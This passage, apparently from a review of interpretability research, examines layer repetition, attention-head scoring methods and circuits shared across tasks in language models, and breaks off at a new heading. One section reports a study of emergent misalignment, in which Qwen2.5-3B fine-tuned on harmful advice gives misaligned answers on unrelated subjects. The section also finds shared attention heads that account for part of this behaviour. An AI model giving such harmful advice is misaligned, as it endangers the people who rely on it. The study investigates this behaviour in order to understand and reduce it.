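A researcher who tests many configurations and reports the best one tends to overstate the gain, even if they measure every configuration correctly. Suppose that repeating layers has no effect and that every configuration has a 48% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly. The best of ten configurations would score about 59% on average, and the best of 3,240 about 73%. On new questions, both would average about 48%. Real configurations give many of the same answers, so the overstatement is smaller in practice, but it doesn't disappear.

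The usual remedy is to choose the block on one set of questions and test it on another. xlayn chose the Devstral block after about ten quick trials, then tested it on the 50-question sets. However, the quick trials eventually included some reasoning questions from the same benchmarks, so some questions may have been used for both choosing and testing.

In Ng's scan of Qwen3.5-27B, gains were smaller on larger tests. Running layers 24 to 34 twice raised the combined score on the small arithmetic and EQ-Bench tests by 21.0 points. On the larger tests, the highest combined gain for any of the 397 configurations was 12.9 points. Some of the drop may come from the different mix of questions in the larger arithmetic test. The final four configurations were the best of the 397 on the larger tests, so their gains may also be somewhat overestimated.

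Panuganti (2026) found in *CircuitProbe* that repeating three early layers of Mistral-7B raised its score on a small reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%. These percentages match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17. But on a broader set of 250 questions, the same change lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 47.2%.

Panuganti concludes that repetition helps models with up to about 3 billion parameters and harms those with 7 billion or more. The evidence is weak. Of the six models tested on 250 questions, only TinyLlama changed by more than two standard errors, from 16.4% to 26.4%. The conclusion also conflicts with Ng's view that larger models benefit more.

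### Repeating something useful or disrupting something harmful

The commenter 4bpp offered a different explanation in reply to xlayn. Nothing in training obviously prepares a layer to process its own output usefully, so a second pass may only be able to disrupt the computation. If some later stage of training had weakened the model's reasoning, repeating the layers involved might disrupt the harmful mechanism and raise scores without any extra reasoning.

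4bpp proposed skipping the same layers as a control. If the block does useful reasoning, skipping it should lower the score and repeating it should raise it. If the block mainly interferes with reasoning, skipping it should also raise the score.

Skipping the block is most informative as a control if it improves performance. A drop in performance would leave some doubt, because the same block could do useful work and also take part in a harmful mechanism. In that case, one could run the block once and replace its second write with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector produced the same gain, the content of the second pass couldn't be the cause. One could also add the first write twice without rerunning the block, to test whether a stronger signal is enough.

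Another commenter suggested that a block contains parts of several overlapping circuits. Repeating the block may then help one complete circuit more than it harms the incomplete ones. This would explain why the boundaries matter so much and why some scores fall as others rise.

### Tests in research papers

Most of this evidence comes from blogs, code repositories, model cards and a discussion thread. As of October 2026, there appears to be no peer-reviewed test of Ng's scans, although several preprints have examined the same operation.

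Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, ran the control that 4bpp had asked for, after reading Ng's blog. They repeated and skipped every contiguous block of layers in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, on multiple-choice questions from six subjects. Repeating layers 18 to 22 gave the best improvement. Skipping was harmful until about layer 25 and roughly neutral after that. The most useful block to repeat therefore lies in a region that this model needs, which favours the view that the repetition itself helps over the view that disrupting those layers does. The result covers only one model and one benchmark, and the researchers later found that changes chosen on this benchmark tended to exploit the position of the right answer among the options.

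The main experiments covered six models and used a search to choose blocks of up to four layers to skip or repeat for each mathematics question. A question counted as solved if any attempt gave the right answer. Skipping layers alone corrected many answers and solved more questions than the normal model, and repeating layers alone solved more still. The search was about 1.5 times as likely to correct an answer when the original was already close to the right one, which suggests small adjustments more than new reasoning.

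A fairer test of Ng's idea is to choose one set of changes in advance and apply it to new questions. Westerhoff and colleagues chose one set for each of five difficulty levels and tested each set on 500 new questions. Qwen3-8B averaged 33.0% with the changes and 33.5% without them. Only Qwen3-32B clearly benefited. Its score rose from 35.0% to 44.2% because the changes made it answer before the 50-token limit cut it off. The four-layer limit excludes blocks as long as the one in Qwen2-72B but allows short ones like layers 31 to 33 of Qwen3.5-27B.

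Two other preprints are more favourable. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports "modest but consistent" gains from repeating a range of layers without training, although its method blends the results of successive passes to keep the stream stable. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compares six blocks of four layers each and finds that layers 8 to 11 and 12 to 15 were usually the best to repeat. Its models were trained to use the repeated block, so the result is stronger evidence for a special role for middle layers than for Ng's claim about unmodified models.

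## Measuring single attention heads

Bypassing or repeating a layer treats its attention heads and MLP block as one unit. Two tasks that need the same layer may use different heads within it, and heads in one layer can cancel each other out, as in the earlier four-head example. Researchers therefore often score heads one at a time. The four usual methods differ in how much compute they need and which effects they capture.

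### Four ways to score a head

Direct logit attribution measures how far a head's write favours one answer over another. If v is the head's write at the final token, and u_Paris and u_Rome are the vectors that the unembedding matrix holds for the two answers, the score is

v · (u_Paris − u_Rome)

Ignoring the final normalisation, a score of 1.5 means that the head's output directly raises the logit of "Paris" by 1.5 relative to "Rome". The score includes only this direct effect, so a head that matters mainly through its effect on later layers may score close to zero.

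Head ablation removes one head's write and compares the outputs:

y(intact model) − y(model without the head)

Here y can be the logit difference between the two answers, the probability of the correct answer, or accuracy over many prompts. As with other ablations, the score includes both direct and indirect effects.

Head patching needs two prompts. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used lists of word pairs such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", where the answer is "dirty". In the corrupted version, "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", the pairs no longer share a relation. They ran the model on the corrupted prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over clean prompts, and measured

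P(dirty | corrupted prompt, head replaced) − P(dirty | corrupted prompt)

This is the indirect effect from causal tracing, applied to one head. It also includes effects through later layers.

Attribution patching estimates the result of patching without doing it. The researcher runs both prompts and computes the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the head's write. The estimate is

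(v_clean − v_corrupted) · g

One backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients during training, gives g for every head at once. The gradient includes the effects of later layers, but the estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from one write to the other.

| Method | Model runs, Pythia-410M (384 heads) | Model runs, Llama-3.1-70B (5,120 heads) | Effects captured |
|---|---|---|---|
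| Direct logit attribution | 1 | 1 | Direct only |
| Head ablation | 385 | 5,121 | Direct and through later layers |
| Head patching | 386 | 5,122 | Direct and through later layers |
| Attribution patching | 2, plus a backward pass | 2, plus a backward pass | Both, approximately |

These figures are for scoring every head on one prompt or pair of prompts. The saving is larger still when scoring the connections between components, because exact patching needs one run per connection. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of connections at about 10,000 even in GPT-2 Small.

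The gradient estimate fails where the output is locally flat. Suppose that "Paris" leads "Rome" by 6 logits in the clean run, so its probability is 99.75% if these are the only two options. Patching in a head's corrupted write lowers the lead by 8 logits, to −2, and the probability falls to 12%. But at a lead of 6, the probability changes by only about 0.25 percentage points per logit, so the gradient predicts a fall of 2 points instead of 88. One remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also uses the rate at which the gradient changes.

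*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution patching with full patching in Llama-3.1-70B. The effect sizes from the two methods had a correlation of 0.98, and the methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads. The correlation between the complete rankings was only 0.60. Attribution patching was therefore reliable for finding the strongest heads in this model, but much less reliable for ordering the many weak ones.

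### Disagreements between the methods

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, applied direct attribution, ablation and patching to the same heads. Pythia-410M received 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 As, and had to continue with "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. The researchers measured how far the model's preference between the two words shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and looked for the heads responsible. They repeated the experiment with four orderings of the symbols.

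For each ordering, they drew 500 sets of heads and added up the direct attributions in each set. These sums correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablating the whole set, and at 0.76 to 0.88 with the effect of patching it. At the lowest correlation, direct attribution leaves about 43% of the variation in patching effects unexplained. That is good enough for a first filter, and Li and colleagues used it as one, keeping the 192 heads with the largest attributions and testing those by intervention.

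Ablation and patching also favoured different heads. The researchers gave each set of heads a removal score, the share of the shift that disappears when they zero those heads. They also gave it a recovery score, which is how closely patching the heads from the other condition reproduces the shift. Both scores have a maximum of 1. Sets chosen only for removal averaged 0.89 for removal and 0.65 for recovery, while sets chosen only for recovery averaged 0.73 for removal and 0.90 for recovery. The researchers then compared both kinds with sets chosen for the two scores together. The heads in common made up only 58% of all the heads involved for the removal-only sets and 65% for the recovery-only sets.

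Ablation can disrupt a response without moving it towards the response for the other count, which would give high removal and low recovery. Patching can move the response even if other heads would have preserved the shift after ablation. If a researcher runs only one test, the heads they identify as the circuit may therefore depend on which test they chose.

Even a group of heads that passes both tests may not be the only one. When all the Bs came first, zeroing head 2 of layer 10 removed 91% of the shift. But patching twelve other heads, which the researchers had selected for the reverse order, gave a recovery score of 0.96 on the same prompts. All twelve are in layers 11 to 20, so they may pass on or build on what the head in layer 10 writes, which would make the two groups parts of one pathway.

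### Emotion heads in every layer

The earlier experiments on emotion mostly tested how a model recognises a feeling. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct expresses one. They gave it 480 short descriptions of everyday events, free of emotional words, with an instruction such as "Always reply in anger". For each of six emotions, they computed a direction in the residual stream at every layer, roughly the average vector for that emotion minus the average over all six.

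To score a head, they zeroed it and measured how far the residual stream at the last token moved back along the emotion direction just after that attention sublayer. Because this ablation measures the effect only at the head's own layer, the score behaves more like direct attribution than like an ablation that measures the final output. They scored each MLP neuron by multiplying its activation by how far its output vector points along the emotion direction.

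The researchers then tested the selected components on new descriptions. They zeroed the top k heads in every layer at once, with k from 1 to 8, and added up the remaining emotion scores over all layers. The total fell steeply for the first few heads and then levelled off. The curve for neurons had the same shape: it fell sharply at two and four neurons per layer and changed little after that, up to 128. Zeroing the same number of random components had almost no effect.

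Even the smallest step removes 28 heads spread across the model's 28 layers, so this result doesn't establish that a small part of the model produces emotion. The curve shows that a few heads in each layer account for most of the effect this score measures, but it leaves open whether a few layers account for most of the effect in the whole model. Ranking the heads of all layers together or removing the top heads from one layer at a time would help to answer that. Because the total measures the stream's direction, a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the reply stops sounding angry.

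The paper's best-known figure, 99.65%, comes from adding activity instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues built a circuit for each emotion from 560 heads and neurons, an average of ten per sublayer. Every sublayer got a minimum number, and those with more influence on the final emotion got more. The researchers then dropped the instruction to use an emotion and shifted these components' activations by the average change that the emotion normally causes. GPT-4o-mini judged that 99.65% of the replies had the intended emotion, compared with 98.96% when the researchers told the model which emotion to use and 91.22% when they added emotion directions to the residual stream in layers 11 to 20.

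Stimulating these components is therefore enough to produce an emotional style, but that doesn't show that the model needs them. The quota put part of the circuit in every layer by design, so the control result can't support the idea that emotion depends on a few layers.

The circuits for different emotions had an average overlap of 0.45 in their heads and only 0.06 in their neurons. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that emotions share attention pathways but have their own neurons. Some of the difference must come from chance, because a layer of this model has about two dozen heads and thousands of neurons, which makes two circuits more likely to share a head than a neuron.

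### Representing a pattern and producing the answer

Pinier and colleagues ranked the heads of all layers together. They tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families, on sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", which should continue with "risk". The words vary between items, but sequences of this type always follow the pattern AAABAAA → B.

The study ranked every head by causal importance, using attribution patching, and separately by how well its output represented the pattern. The second ranking used 1,200 items in English words, German words and symbols, with and without multiple-choice options. A head ranked high if its outputs were similar for items with the same pattern, whatever the words or format. A third ranking favoured heads whose outputs distinguished the patterns in a similar way to brain recordings from people doing the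 same task.

The researchers then zeroed heads in order, starting from the top of each ranking, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 125 heads in the causal ranking (2.4% of all heads) lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy reached zero after 800 heads were removed. The table gives the largest drop in excess of the drop from random removal, averaged over the 17 models.

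| Ranking | Largest extra loss (percentage points) | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Causal importance | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Representing the pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain recordings | 12.8 | 24.5% |

Heads that represent the pattern contribute, since removing them did more harm than random removal in all 17 models. But representing the pattern is a poor predictor of which heads matter most. One weakness is that the random sets had the same number of heads as the ranked sets but were not matched by layer. If the causal heads cluster in a few critical layers, part of the 42.6 points may come from damaging those layers, regardless of which heads are removed there. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that layer-matched controls would help to separate the effect of the heads from the effect of their layers.

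The best figures on the overlap between the two kinds of head come from Opiełka and colleagues, who studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms and translations. They used full patching for the causal ranking and counted the heads near the top of both rankings. The last column gives the overlap expected if both sets of 100 heads were chosen at random.

| Model | Shared heads in top 10 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
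|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The strongest heads of each kind are almost entirely different. Further down the rankings, the overlap is at least about three times the chance level. Opiełka and colleagues' description, "largely distinct", is therefore fair for the top heads but too strong for the rest.

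Yet when they averaged each score over all the heads in a layer, the two kinds of head appeared at similar depths. Someone who measured only layers could easily conclude that one mechanism both represents the relation and produces the answer. This is perhaps the clearest case of a coarse measurement hiding a real distinction. But the distinction is between two groups of heads inside the same layers, and it doesn't show that those layers serve unrelated tasks.

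In an experiment on Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers summed the outputs of the top heads of each kind on antonym prompts and added each sum to the residual stream while the model processed "salty". When the antonym prompts were ordinary English lists, both vectors made "sweet" much more likely. When the prompts were multiple-choice questions, the vector from the representing heads still raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points, but the vector from the causal heads raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the multiple-choice answers began with one. The causal heads seem to carry the format of the answer along with its meaning.

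Where a head attends is an even weaker sign of its importance. Pinier and colleagues found many heads that attend to the odd symbol out, such as "risk" in the sequence above. In five of the eight patterns, that symbol is the correct answer, and people also looked at it. Removing the 800 heads of Llama-3.1-70B that best fitted this profile lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%.

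### Heads behind emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They wanted to know whether the same attention heads were responsible for the misalignment in all three.

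One study combined a residual-stream measurement with head patching. For each fine-tuned model, it subtracted the average stream over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones to get a direction at layer 23 of 36. It then copied one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the stream at layer 23 turned towards that direction. This gave each of the 368 heads in layers 0 to 22 a score.

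Heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18 were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were chosen at random from the 368 heads, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be below one in a thousand. The top five heads together reproduced between about a fifth and a half of the shift towards misalignment at layer 23, which means much of the shift comes from elsewhere.

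To test behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir generated answers with the fine-tuned models while replacing the outputs of the five heads with those of the original model.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With five selected heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

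The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, a control missing from the ablation curves above. The reduction therefore depends on which heads the researchers replaced, not just on the layers. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tuned models. Transplanting their outputs from one model to another preserved, on average, 59% to 119% of the effect that the target model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

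The evidence comes from 16 answers to each of nine test prompts, graded by another language model. All three fine-tunes started from the same weights and produced the same kind of misbehaviour, so the result suggests that one behaviour, learned in three ways, relies on shared heads. Whether those heads also matter for unrelated abilities has barely been tested. The number of correct answers to 30 mathematics questions changed by at most one, which makes general damage less likely.

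### Heads that share keys and values

The number of important heads may also depend on the design of the attention sublayer. In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own query, key and value matrices. Queries and keys determine how much attention each position gets, and values determine what information the head moves. To save memory, grouped-query attention has several heads share the same keys and values. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that this sharing concentrates circuits into very few heads.

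He compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were identifying who receives an object in sentences about two people, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling a fact. The table shows how many heads he had to remove, strongest first, to cut performance on each task by 80%.

| Model | Two names | Repeated sequence | Facts known to all models in the family |
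|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The gap is large, but several things weaken the explanation. The two families differ in training data and training method as well as in attention, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models could isolate the cause. The experiments may also remove different units in each family. In Qwen2.5-7B, 28 query heads share four sets of keys and values, so disabling one set affects seven heads at once. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper also gives conflicting counts of the heads for factual recall, with eight in the text and one in the table.

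The location of the bottleneck matters more for the idea of shared layers. In the two larger Qwen models, it was in layer 0 for two quite different tasks, names and facts, and disabling all the attention in that layer removed 97% and 93% of factual accuracy. But layer 0 was also critical for nearly every task in the bypass experiments. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle of the model, which did no harm. Removing another head in layer 0, or testing whether the model could still write fluent text without the selected head, would have been more informative.

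Results from other models also suggest that grouped-query attention doesn't guarantee a tiny circuit. Llama-3.1-70B uses it too, and Pinier and colleagues had to remove between 80 and 125 of its heads to reduce its performance on the pattern task to chance.

### When a head is the wrong unit

A head can take part in several functions. Li and colleagues chose eight heads of Pythia-410M using only strings of symbols and yes-or-no answers. They zeroed these heads while the model read sixteen short reports and judged which of two states, such as an open or closed item, had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads chosen on the reports. The heads may weigh evidence in both tasks, or they may only help to write "yes" and "no". A score for the whole head can't distinguish these possibilities, and any overlap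 between the circuits of different tasks is ambiguous in the same way.

One can split a head's contribution further by patching only its attention weights or only what it writes given those weights. For the layer 10 head that dominated when the Bs came first, the recovery score was 0.88 for the written content and 0.35 for the attention weights. When the Cs came first, the leading heads scored 0.61 for the written content and 0.72 for the attention weights. So heads that matter for the same kind of decision can contribute in different ways, and a single ablation score would not show the difference.

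The opposite problem is a function spread over several heads. Suppose one head gives half its attention to the current token and half to the previous one, while another gives all its attention to the previous token. If both transform what they read in the same way, adding the first head's write to minus half of the second leaves only information from the current token:

(0.5, 0.5) − 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.5)

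where the first number in each pair is for the previous token. Neither head alone selects the current token in this way, but the two together do, as long as their writes point in opposite directions. Either head can also contribute to other combinations. A researcher who scores heads separately would give each a share of several functions and might recognise none of them.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such combinations in an 18-layer transformer (*Progress on Attention*, 2025). They trained a second network to imitate one layer using 100,000 features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature moves one kind of information, and its attention pattern can be any weighted mixture of the patterns of the layer's heads. A version in which each feature had to use a single head usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy,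 and its features were harder to interpret.

That result is expected if each function is spread over several heads. The experiment also produced evidence that the same heads carry out many related jobs. Features that continue a repeated sequence relied mainly on heads already known for this, and several of these features often used nearly the same mixture of heads but moved different information.

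Some functions may span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained a similar feature model on the values that heads compute in layers 4 and 10, first for each layer separately, then for both together. At the same accuracy, the joint model needed about half as many active features as the two separate models combined. This suggests that heads six layers apart carry some of the same features. If so, neither a single head nor a single layer is a natural unit for describing those features.

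The researchers describe this work as preliminary, like experiments someone might share at a lab meeting. The features describe what attention computes and were chosen for being compact. In these comparisons, the researchers didn't remove any features to see what the model would lose without them. The comparisons are a reason to be careful with lists of important heads, but they don't yet provide a tested replacement.

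## Components shared by the circuits of different tasks

Researchers can check whether different tasks need the same heads by building a circuit for each task and counting the components the circuits share. They can also remove one task's circuit and test the model on another task.

### Two copying tasks in GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first is the task from the John and Mary example. After a sentence about Matthew and Robert, the model should complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the second, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and includes a question about the pencil's colour.

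They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They first looked for heads that directly affect the answer, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2% for either task, 25 did so for both, which gives the paper's well-known figure of 78%.

The two circuits also work in similar steps. Some heads detect a repeated word, "Robert" in one task and "pencil" in the other, and later heads, called mover heads, copy one of the candidate answers to the final position. Only the middle step differs. In the first task, "inhibition" heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in the second, "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the object in the question.

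An intervention gives better evidence of a common mechanism than the number of shared heads. GPT-2 Medium got 49.6% of the colour questions right, and its inhibition heads were active but sent a noisy signal. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the names circuit. The researchers conclude that a fairly small number of general algorithms might explain much of what a language model does.

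However, both tasks involve copying a word from the prompt, and the researchers chose them because they expected a similar solution. They also note that a circuit found earlier in GPT-2 Small, for a task about greater numbers, shares essentially no heads with the names circuit. This is evidence against the existence of a set of heads that every task needs. The researchers patched only the paths between heads, so neither circuit could include an MLP block, even an important one.

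### Measuring reuse, necessity and specificity

Li and Subramani included MLP blocks and chose tasks with less in common: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a school science test. They studied two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and one Qwen3 model, each with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they built circuits from 1,000 examples and tested them on 200 others.

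An attribution method scores every component on each example, and the top 10% form that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of the example circuits. The main results use these two thresholds, but the researchers also varied both.

Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Suppose that four examples have circuits of three components each:

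ABC, ABD, ABE, ACF

A appears four times, B three times and C twice, so the task's circuit is ABC. It covers all of the first example's circuit and two-thirds of each of the others, so reuse is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 4 = 75%.

A component can score highly on every example without doing anything useful, so the researchers also removed the task's circuit and compared the damage with a control. The control removes a random set of other components, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. If the intact model scores 80%, removing the circuit lowers this to 20%, and removing the random set lowers it to 60%, then

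necessity = (60 − 20) / 80 = 0.5

The specificity gap is the drop in a task's score when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when each of the other tasks' circuits is removed. In the same example, removing the task's own circuit lowers its score by 60 points. If removing the other five tasks' circuits lowers it by 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65 points, the average is 55 and the gap is 60 − 55 = 5 points. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit does about as much harm, on average, as removing the task's own.

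### Whole components and single neurons

Li and Subramani built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which they call components, and another from individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. They used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG is the version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points. RelP replaces the gradient with a different rule for dividing credit among earlier components.

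Under EAP-IG, median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. So in addition, for instance, almost the same components rank highly on every problem, but the high-ranking neurons mostly differ from one problem to the next. Specificity is higher for neurons than for components. The table gives the average gap over the six tasks, in accuracy points.

| Model | Components, EAP-IG | Neurons, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, RelP |
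|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 26.0 | 13.1 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 31.4 | 13.7 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.2 | 26.4 | 1.1 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | 43.5 | −1.0 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 29.4 | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Removing the component circuit for addition harms a science test about as much as removing the science test's own component circuit, but with neuron circuits, removing a task's own circuit does far more harm than removing another task's. The neuron circuits' average necessity under EAP-IG was 0.49, close to the 0.56 for component circuits, so they aren't specific just because they are weak. Under mean ablation, the gap between a task's own circuit and the others was 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons, similar to the gaps under zero ablation.

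High reuse alone is weak evidence of a learned mechanism. Li and Subramani followed the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B through training on about 4 trillion tokens, counting only components that appeared in at least 95% of example circuits. Reuse was highest, at 44–67%, in the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still near chance on addition and on the science and colour questions. An earlier version of the paper, which used smaller circuits and a simpler attribution method, found reuse of 46–54% before training began. Some of the reuse must therefore come from the architecture and the way the score works.

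### The 17 components in all six circuits

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. This is the most direct evidence in this literature that unrelated tasks rely on some of the same parts of a model. In an experiment reported in the earlier version of the paper, removing only the components shared by two tasks' circuits did substantially more damage than removing a random set of the same size.

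These 17 components occupy at least 14 of the model's 28 layers, so the result supports shared components much better than it supports a small set of shared layers. Fourteen of the components are MLP blocks, and each layer has only one. The other three are heads in layers 4, 9 and 15. Li and Subramani don't list the layers of the MLP blocks, so the heads could add up to three more layers.

It also doesn't show that each of the 14 blocks is critical as measured by layer bypass. The researchers removed whole circuits, which contain dozens of components, and a block can rank in the top 10% without being essential by itself.

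We can estimate how much sharing to expect by chance from the sizes of the circuits. The six circuits contain roughly 28, 21, 20, 19, 16 and 16 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. If each task's blocks were a random selection, the expected number in all six would be

28 × (28/28) × (21/28) × (20/28) × (19/28) × (16/28) × (16/28) ≈ 3

The six circuits actually share 14 blocks. Each circuit also contains about 29 to 46 of the 672 heads, so the number of heads expected in all six by chance is far below one. That makes the three shared heads even more surprising than the 14 blocks. The tasks aren't fully independent, though, because two are versions of the same science test and three use a multiple-choice format.

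The researchers recorded where the three heads attended from the final token on 16 prompts from each task. Head 10 of layer 4 put 76% of its attention on the beginning-of-text marker, which makes it an attention sink, a head that attends mostly to the first token. This marker is the same in every prompt, so it carries no information about the question. The head may contribute through the rest of its attention, or at other positions.

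Head 18 of layer 15, by contrast, gave 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. It gave 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the names in the names task, and 47% to the words "true" and "false" in Boolean logic. It could be fetching whatever the question is about, though attention weights alone can't establish that. Head 21 of layer 9 is in between, with 42% of its attention on the first token and 39% on the body of the prompt.

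A researcher who examined only heads would miss 14 of these 17 components. But pairs of tasks do share many heads. Two circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share about 30 components on average, and at most about 18 of those can be MLP blocks. That leaves at least 12 heads, compared with about two if each circuit's heads were chosen at random.

### The size of an MLP block

Some of this overlap may arise only because MLP blocks are large units. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of them, each with 9,216 neurons, so circuits made mostly of MLP blocks are bound to overlap.

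The number of heads and blocks in each circuit explains most of the overlap between tasks in the Gemma models. The task circuits of Gemma 2 2B contain roughly 19 to 24 of the 26 blocks and few or no heads. Two of these circuits share about 20 components on average, and random sets with the same numbers of heads and blocks would share about 18. These numbers explain less of the overlap in Llama-3.2-3B, where two circuits share 30 components on average and random sets would share about 16.

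The size of the units also affects the specificity gap. Removing a component circuit from Gemma 2 2B deletes most of the model's MLP blocks, which could ruin almost any ability and so leave the gap near zero whatever the remaining components did. The model's neuron circuits contain an average of 2,242 of its 239,616 neurons, or about 1%. Comparing component circuits with neuron circuits therefore changes both the unit and the share of the model removed.

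Results for circuits of other sizes suggest that the amount removed matters. When the researchers kept the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the average gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. When they kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. But even the larger neuron circuits were much more specific than the component circuits, so the amount removed probably isn't the whole explanation.

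The control for necessity has a related problem, because the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B includes all 28 MLP blocks and leaves none for a matched random set. Ablating a control with fewer MLP blocks than the circuit will probably do less damage, making the circuit look more necessary than it is.

### Splitting the residual stream into features

Li and Subramani also built circuits in Gemma 2 2B from a third kind of unit, obtained with sparse autoencoders. This test bears on the claim that the residual stream is too coarse to study. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The researchers used one for the stream after each of the 26 layers, with about 16,000 features per layer, and the features served as the units of the circuits.

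The feature circuits were almost as specific as the neuron circuits. As a share of each task's normal accuracy, the average gap was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 features.

The residual stream contains information that separates the tasks, and autoencoders can find it by splitting the stream vector into features. This measurement of the stream separated the tasks better than removing whole heads and MLP blocks did. However, the features don't show which component wrote them. The autoencoders also left 6% to 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and the researchers didn't change that part of the stream when they removed features.

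The features that appear most consistently in a task's circuits may have little to do with choosing the answer, so a circuit that includes only those features can miss the ones that do. In the names task, removing the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the example circuits left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features made the correct name vastly less likely. The researchers conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while different features select "Matthew" in one example and another name in the next.

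### Two attribution methods, two sets of components

The list of shared components depends heavily on the attribution method. Li and Subramani measure overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For component circuits, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The average overlap was 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, and 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

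The methods also differ in the depth of the circuits they find. Component circuits from EAP-IG generally lie earliest in the model, and those from RelP lie latest. A researcher could therefore place the shared components in earlier or later layers depending on which method they used.

Ablation gives some reason to prefer EAP-IG to RelP for components. EAP-IG circuits had an average necessity of 0.56, compared with 0.11 for RelP, so removing a RelP circuit did little more damage than removing a random set. Part of this difference may come from the shortage of MLP blocks for the random control sets. For neurons, the two methods gave nearly the same necessity and similar specificity gaps, although they selected mostly different neurons. The evidence that neuron circuits are more specific is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular circuit, including the set of 17, contains the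 right neurons.

### One head for copying and addition

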